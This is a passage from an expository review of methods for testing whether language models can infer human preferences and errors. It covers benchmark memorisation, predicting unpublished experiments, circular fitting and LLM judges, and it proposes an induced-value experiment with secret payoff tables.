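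Rewording the questions helps only if the model has memorised the exact text. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) studied memorisation of MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. Searching the web for the questions suggested that memorisation affected 13.8% of the exam, while probing the models' behaviour suggested 72.5%. The paper concludes that when a model has picked up the content from many scattered sources, only testing it on new material can reveal this.

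A model that has never seen an experiment's data may still have read a summary of its conclusions. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested how strongly such summaries affect a model's choices by showing GPT-4o the abstract of a research review on loss aversion, then offering it coin tosses that could win $6 or lose between $2 and $10. When the abstract reported that losses count 1.96 times as much as equal gains, GPT-4o's choices implied a ratio of 1.79. When the abstract reported a ratio of 1.07, the choices implied 1.04, and with no abstract they implied 1.09.

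Some of this happened because the prompt told the model to use only the information provided. A summary in a prompt also influences a model more directly than one in its training data. But the two abstracts came from analyses of the same studies, so psychologists themselves disagree about how loss-averse people are. A model that shows the textbook amount of loss aversion may be matching the textbook rather than people's behavior. Testing models on findings that later failed to replicate would help distinguish these possibilities, since a model that relies on the literature should predict the original result.

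### Experiments the model cannot have read

The most direct way to avoid circularity is to use experiments whose results were not public when developers collected the training data. In *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, published in *Nature*, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments and compared 469 predicted effects with the real ones. The correlation was high, including for studies that were not public by the model's training cutoff. An earlier version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported correlations of 0.85 overall and 0.90 for unpublished studies.

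Memory of published results therefore can't explain GPT-4's success. But new survey experiments often resemble old ones, and the ones here measured how messages change people's answers, not how people fall short of their aims. GPT-4 was also about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts, as we would expect if it had learned what people believe about each other. Liu and colleagues suspect it did this for gambles.

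The predicted effects were also about twice the real size, as Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology notes in a commentary. A correlation doesn't measure this error, but the error would distort inferences about people's preferences. Suppose that describing a ticket attractively raises the share of money-seekers who take it from 30% to 40%, while people who enjoy gambling take it 80% of the time either way. Seeing someone take the attractively described ticket should then double the odds that they enjoy gambling (0.8/0.4). A model that doubles the effect of the description predicts 50% for money-seekers, so it would multiply the odds by only 1.6 (0.8/0.5).

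Researchers could instead tell a model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date, but *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) cites evidence that this only partly suppresses later facts. It describes a safer test, in which models answer questions about events that haven't happened yet. This is easy to arrange for gambles, because a computer can generate new problems and researchers can record the model's predictions before people make their choices.

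A model can still apply a theory it has read about to new problems. A model that learned prospect theory from a textbook and applies it correctly is still useful in practice. But the broader hope is that language models also know about human errors that no one has written a theory of, so a test should include some of those errors.

### Controlling the training text

Researchers who train their own model can choose its training data. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) describes a fairly small model trained from scratch on published neuroscience papers, with every test item left out. It still predicted results better than human experts. Arithmetic-GPT is a more extreme version of the same control, because its training data contained no sentences about people.

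Researchers could run a similar experiment on human error by training two models on the same text, but with everything about behavioural economics removed for one of them. If both models predicted that people overweight small chances, they must have learned it from descriptions of what people do, not from the theory. Filtering would be imperfect because popular books have spread these ideas into ordinary writing. A small model's failure to make the prediction might also only reflect its size.

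Training a separate model for every such question takes a lot of compute. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) shows that researchers can plant the material for many experiments in a single training run and measure the effect of each. In its one-billion-parameter model, the effect of a small amount of test contamination had almost completely disappeared by the end of training. A few copies of an obscure dataset in the training data may therefore do little harm, but this result is less reassuring for prospect theory, which appears in many textbooks and articles.

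### Knowledge that comes from the fitting

When researchers use human choices to fit a regression to a model's embeddings, they can credit the model with knowledge that came from those choices, as work on Arithmetic-GPT showed.

Even a small adjustment can add information. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each type of bias to check whether their small bias-judging model tended to pick the wrong answer, and reversed its scores if it did. After this correction, the model was right 82.2% of the time. A model that is reliably wrong carries information about a bias, but the researchers needed the labels to tell which answer was the biased one.

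The simplest way to avoid circularity is to fix the whole procedure, including the prompt and the temperature, before collecting any choices. If some fitting is unavoidable, every competing model should be fitted to the same data and tested on people whose preferences were not used in the fitting.

*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) measures what a language model contributes by its "equivalent sample size", the amount of data from a task that an ordinary algorithm needs to predict as well as the language model. If a simple regression catches up after 50 choices, the language model contained little information about the task, whereas needing 50,000 would mean it contained a great deal. The result depends on the algorithm chosen for comparison, and memorised results would raise it just as real understanding would.

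### Judges who share the model's assumptions

Testing preference inference requires knowing what people really want, and the test risks being circular if a language model decides this. For one dataset of 205 questions, Horter and colleagues had a language model select the answer that best fitted a given bias. ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking then told these answers apart from the correct ones 98.0% of the time. The correct answers came with the dataset, so the result does measure whether ChatGPT could recognise them. But a language model had chosen the biased answers as typical of each bias, which may have made them easy for another language model to spot.

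The raters in that study were also simulated. Horter and colleagues created the errors themselves by marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four, so they knew which preferences were errors. Real raters might favour an answer for reasons that aren't on any list of biases.

Language models can also make elementary mistakes when they judge preferences. Yechiam and Tarabeih told GPT-4o that two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had equal value and that people preferred 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas. Anyone indifferent between the currencies would choose the 28, so the choice doesn't show a liking for Tenits. GPT-4o inferred such a liking in every response. The prompt encouraged this inference by saying that people "tend to treat them differently", but a judge of preferences should be able to ignore such a hint when the choices don't support it.

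Using human judges avoids errors that only language models make, but not errors that models learned from people. If people and models both expect others to be more rational than they are, they will agree and both be wrong. The close match between GPT-4o and the students who ranked candy choices could come from such a shared error. Adding more judges wouldn't help, because they would make the same error.

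### Preferences the experimenter already knows

A test that scores only how well a model predicts actions needs no judge, but in the simulated mazes of Shah and colleagues, the best predictor recovered almost none of the reward. Fine-tuned models also kept most of their accuracy when researchers deleted the instructions that usually state the participant's goal.

Economists can make the right answer known by using payments to give people preferences, a method Vernon Smith described in *Induced Value Theory* (1976). For example, an experimenter might promise a buyer $5 for a token, so that the buyer gains $2 by buying it for $3. The method requires that people want more money, that their payment depends on their choices, and that the payment outweighs other motives, such as boredom or a wish to please. Participants should also know only their own payoffs, so that envy and generosity don't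 interfere.

An experimenter could use this method to create the two kinds of ticket-taker from the earlier examples. One group would receive only what the ticket pays. The other would also receive $3 each time they chose the ticket, whether or not it won. The experimenter would then know who had a reason to gamble, and could check whether an observer could identify them from the choices alone.

The payments have to match the preference that the observer is supposed to find. They did not match in the choices13k experiment, where the stated goal was to maximise dollars but losses cost participants nothing.

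Data are easier to collect from games with a known aim. In a rated chess game, nearly everyone wants to win, and a strong chess program can measure how much each move hurts their chances. Researchers have trained a program called Maia on online games to predict the moves of players at different levels, including their mistakes. But because the aim hardly varies, a model can predict the moves without representing the aim. An experimenter could vary the aim by secretly paying some players to lose without making it obvious, which is how Armstrong played against his daughter.

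Simulated people allow exact control over both the preference and the bias. But someone has to specify the bias, so a method may succeed only because its designers expected that kind of error. If a language model plays the simulated person, as in one of the tests by Gelpí and colleagues, the observer and the person may also share tendencies.

An experimenter can also change the bias without changing the preference, for instance by imposing a time limit. If the payments stay the same, an accurate observer should infer the same preferences with and without the limit. Biechy and colleagues used a stronger intervention, forced failures, to expose confirmation bias. But interventions can also change what people want. Someone facing a time limit may care more about finishing than about a few extra cents.

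### Language models with assigned preferences

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026) applied a similar idea to language models. It assigned preferences through written instructions, then tried to recover both the preferences and the models' errors from choices in games.

Three open models played three games with each of 23 profiles. The profiles gave different weights to money, equality and the environment, and varied how much the chooser cared about a partner's money. The games involved contributing to a public good, preventing a shared loss and harvesting a shared resource. The prompt disclosed the partner's fixed rule, so wrong guesses about the partner were less likely to be mistaken for preferences.

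The rationality model gave each action a the probability

P(a) = (1 − ε) · [(1 − ω) · p_full(a) + ω · p_one(a)] + ε / n

p_full comes from planning to the end of the game, and p_one from looking one step ahead. ω is the chance of looking only one step ahead, ε is the chance of picking at random, and n is the number of actions. Both p terms use the Boltzmann rule with an adjustment for repeating the previous action, and p_full can also give less weight to later rewards. The researchers made the preference weights sum to one to keep their scale separate from β.

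The correlation between assigned and inferred preferences was between 0.87 and 0.92, depending on the game. It was 0.83 for a separate set of choice tasks that economists and psychologists use to measure preferences. Averages for particular weights show where the method did less well:

| Assigned weight | Inferred from games | Inferred from separate tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Equality, −1 (wants a larger gap) | −0.99 | −0.97 |
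| Equality, −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Equality, 1 (wants a smaller gap) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Money, 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Money, 1/2 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Money, 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

Extreme preferences were easy to recover from the games, but weights of one third and one half on money produced almost the same estimates. The inferred weights also depended on the game. Models told to care only about the environment had an average inferred environmental weight of 0.99 in the game about a shared loss and 0.42 in the one about a shared resource.

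When the inferred weight differs from the assigned one, either the inference is wrong or the model didn't adopt the preference it was given. The researchers compared their method with a version that fixed the preferences at the assigned values and fitted only the errors. Letting the preferences vary improved predictions of new choices, and the researchers took this as a sign that the models were acting on preferences somewhat different from the assigned ones. But better prediction is weak evidence for this, as Shah and colleagues found with their mazes. The researchers acknowledge that fitting preferences and errors together doesn't guarantee a unique way to separate them.

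The study also shows the risk of treating a questionnaire as the truth. When the models had no assigned preferences, they valued their partner's money about as much as their own in the separate tasks but gave it almost no weight in the games. Researchers using the tasks as the standard would have judged the inferences from the games to be wrong. Paying human participants avoids some of this ambiguity because it gives them a reason to act on the assigned preference beyond being told to.

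### A test with secret payoff tables

A test could use a language model as the observer and have real people make the choices. Each participant earns red, blue and green tokens. For each participant, a computer randomly assigns values of $5, $2 and $1 per token to the three colours and shows them only to that participant. There are six possible payoff tables, and the observer has to infer which one the participant has.

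In one problem, participants choose between a 5% chance of 20 red tokens and three blue tokens for sure. If red is worth $5 and blue $2, this is the familiar choice between a 5% chance of $100 and a sure $6. Other tables make it a different choice. With β = 1 and Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, the two handwritten rationality models predict:

| Red | Blue | Takes the gamble (Boltzmann) | Takes the gamble (prospect theory) |
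|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $1 | 88% | 99% |
| $5 | $2 | 27% | 94% |
| $2 | $1 | 27% | 68% |
| $1 | $2 | 0.7% | 5% |
| $2 | $5 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| $1 | $5 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Suppose a participant with red at $5 and blue at $2 takes the gamble. Starting from equal odds on all six tables, the Boltzmann observer assigns 19% probability to the true table and 62% to the table in the top row. The prospect-theory observer assigns them 35% and 37%. After five such choices, the Boltzmann observer would favour the top-row table over the true one by about 380 to one.

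The language model would receive each problem six times, once with each payoff table, and estimate how many people with that table would take the gamble. Bayes' rule would then turn these estimates into a probability for each table. The prompt would leave out the participant's earlier choices, so the model couldn't succeed by continuing a pattern.

Each person would choose from 40 pairs of gambles and 40 lists of a dozen token bundles, half of them with a three-second limit. The lists matter because prospect theory doesn't predict which bundles a hurried person will overlook, but a language model might. A computer would generate every problem after the experimenter had fixed the model and the prompt. The experimenter would pay each person according to one of their decisions, chosen at random.

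Each participant's score is −ln(probability given to the true table) after 20 timed choices of each kind. Lower scores are better. Guessing scores ln 6, or 1.79, as does any model whose predictions don't depend on the payoff table. After one choice in the example above, the Boltzmann observer scores 1.67 and the prospect-theory observer scores 1.04.

With 240 people, 40 for each table, the experiment would have about an 87% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 between two observers, if the difference has a standard deviation of 1 across people. An improvement of 0.2 is like raising the probability of the true table from 50% to 61%. A pilot study would have to check the standard deviation and whether the problems are hard enough, because the experiment couldn't rank the observers if they all identified the table within five choices.

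The experimenter would fit β, the prospect-theory parameters and the language model's temperature on people with four of the six tables, then test the fitted values on people with the other two. They would rotate the tables until each had been left out once.

Besides the two handwritten models, the baselines should include the same language model asked directly for the table and a group of people paid to guess it. The experimenter could roughly estimate the best achievable score by scoring an observer that looks up how often other participants with each table made each choice.

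As a control, participants would sometimes choose between one token of each of two colours without a time limit. If they often took the one that paid less, the payments would have failed to induce the preferences, and the experimenter couldn't use the results to judge any observer. The experimenter would also remove the time limit from the language model's prompt. If the model's predictions stayed the same, it would not be accounting for the effect of haste.

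The experimenter should state in advance which results would count against the idea:

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The language model scores no better than the Boltzmann observer | It adds nothing to the standard assumption |
| It predicts choices better but infers the tables no better | It is a predictor of behaviour, not a usable rationality model |
| It beats the Boltzmann observer on gambles but not on lists | It may know only the biases that psychologists have already described |
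| It scores worse than 1.79 for people with one of the tables | It misleads an observer about those people, even if its average is good |
| It favours different tables for the same people when they are hurried | It mistakes the effects of haste for preferences |

Some participants might enjoy gambling for its own sake, which is the one preference the test would not control for. The lists involve no chance, so if a language model did well on both kinds of problem, it would be hard to attribute its success to that preference.

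### Preferences that nobody assigned

A critic could object that this experiment removes the hardest part of the problem. Picking the less valuable tokens is a mistake because the experimenter decided what the tokens are worth. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the payments supply the normative assumption. Outside the experiment, nobody decides what a lottery ticket is worth to the person who buys it, so a language model could infer every payoff table correctly and still treat what an ordinary person does for pleasure as an error. People may also make different mistakes about a career or a marriage than about tokens whose value they have just learned.

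The objection is right about what success would prove, but failure would still be informative. If a language model misreads people's preferences when the answer is known, there is little reason to trust it when the answer is unknown. Experimenters can also narrow the gap by inducing preferences that look less like a desire for money, for example by sending the payment to another participant or delaying it.

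Another way to avoid circularity is to ask people whether the inferred preferences are theirs. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants made a series of choices. In one condition, a model then stated its three main inferences about them, which they could affirm or remove. Participants also compared two profiles of themselves. In the choices-only condition, one profile used dimensions that a language model had found and the other used random ones. This comparison helps show whether people will agree with any plausible description. It can't show that they are right about themselves, and someone may reject an accurate description because it is unflattering.

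Some disagreements about whether a choice is a mistake also depend on facts. If a ticket buyer believes that a 5% chance wins about one time in eight, an observer can correct the belief and see whether the buyer still wants the ticket. If so, calling the purchase a mistake requires some other standard. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, and they defend it only where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. But those experiments measure departures from a standard of rationality that researchers chose, and a buyer who knows the odds and enjoys waiting for the draw may not accept it.
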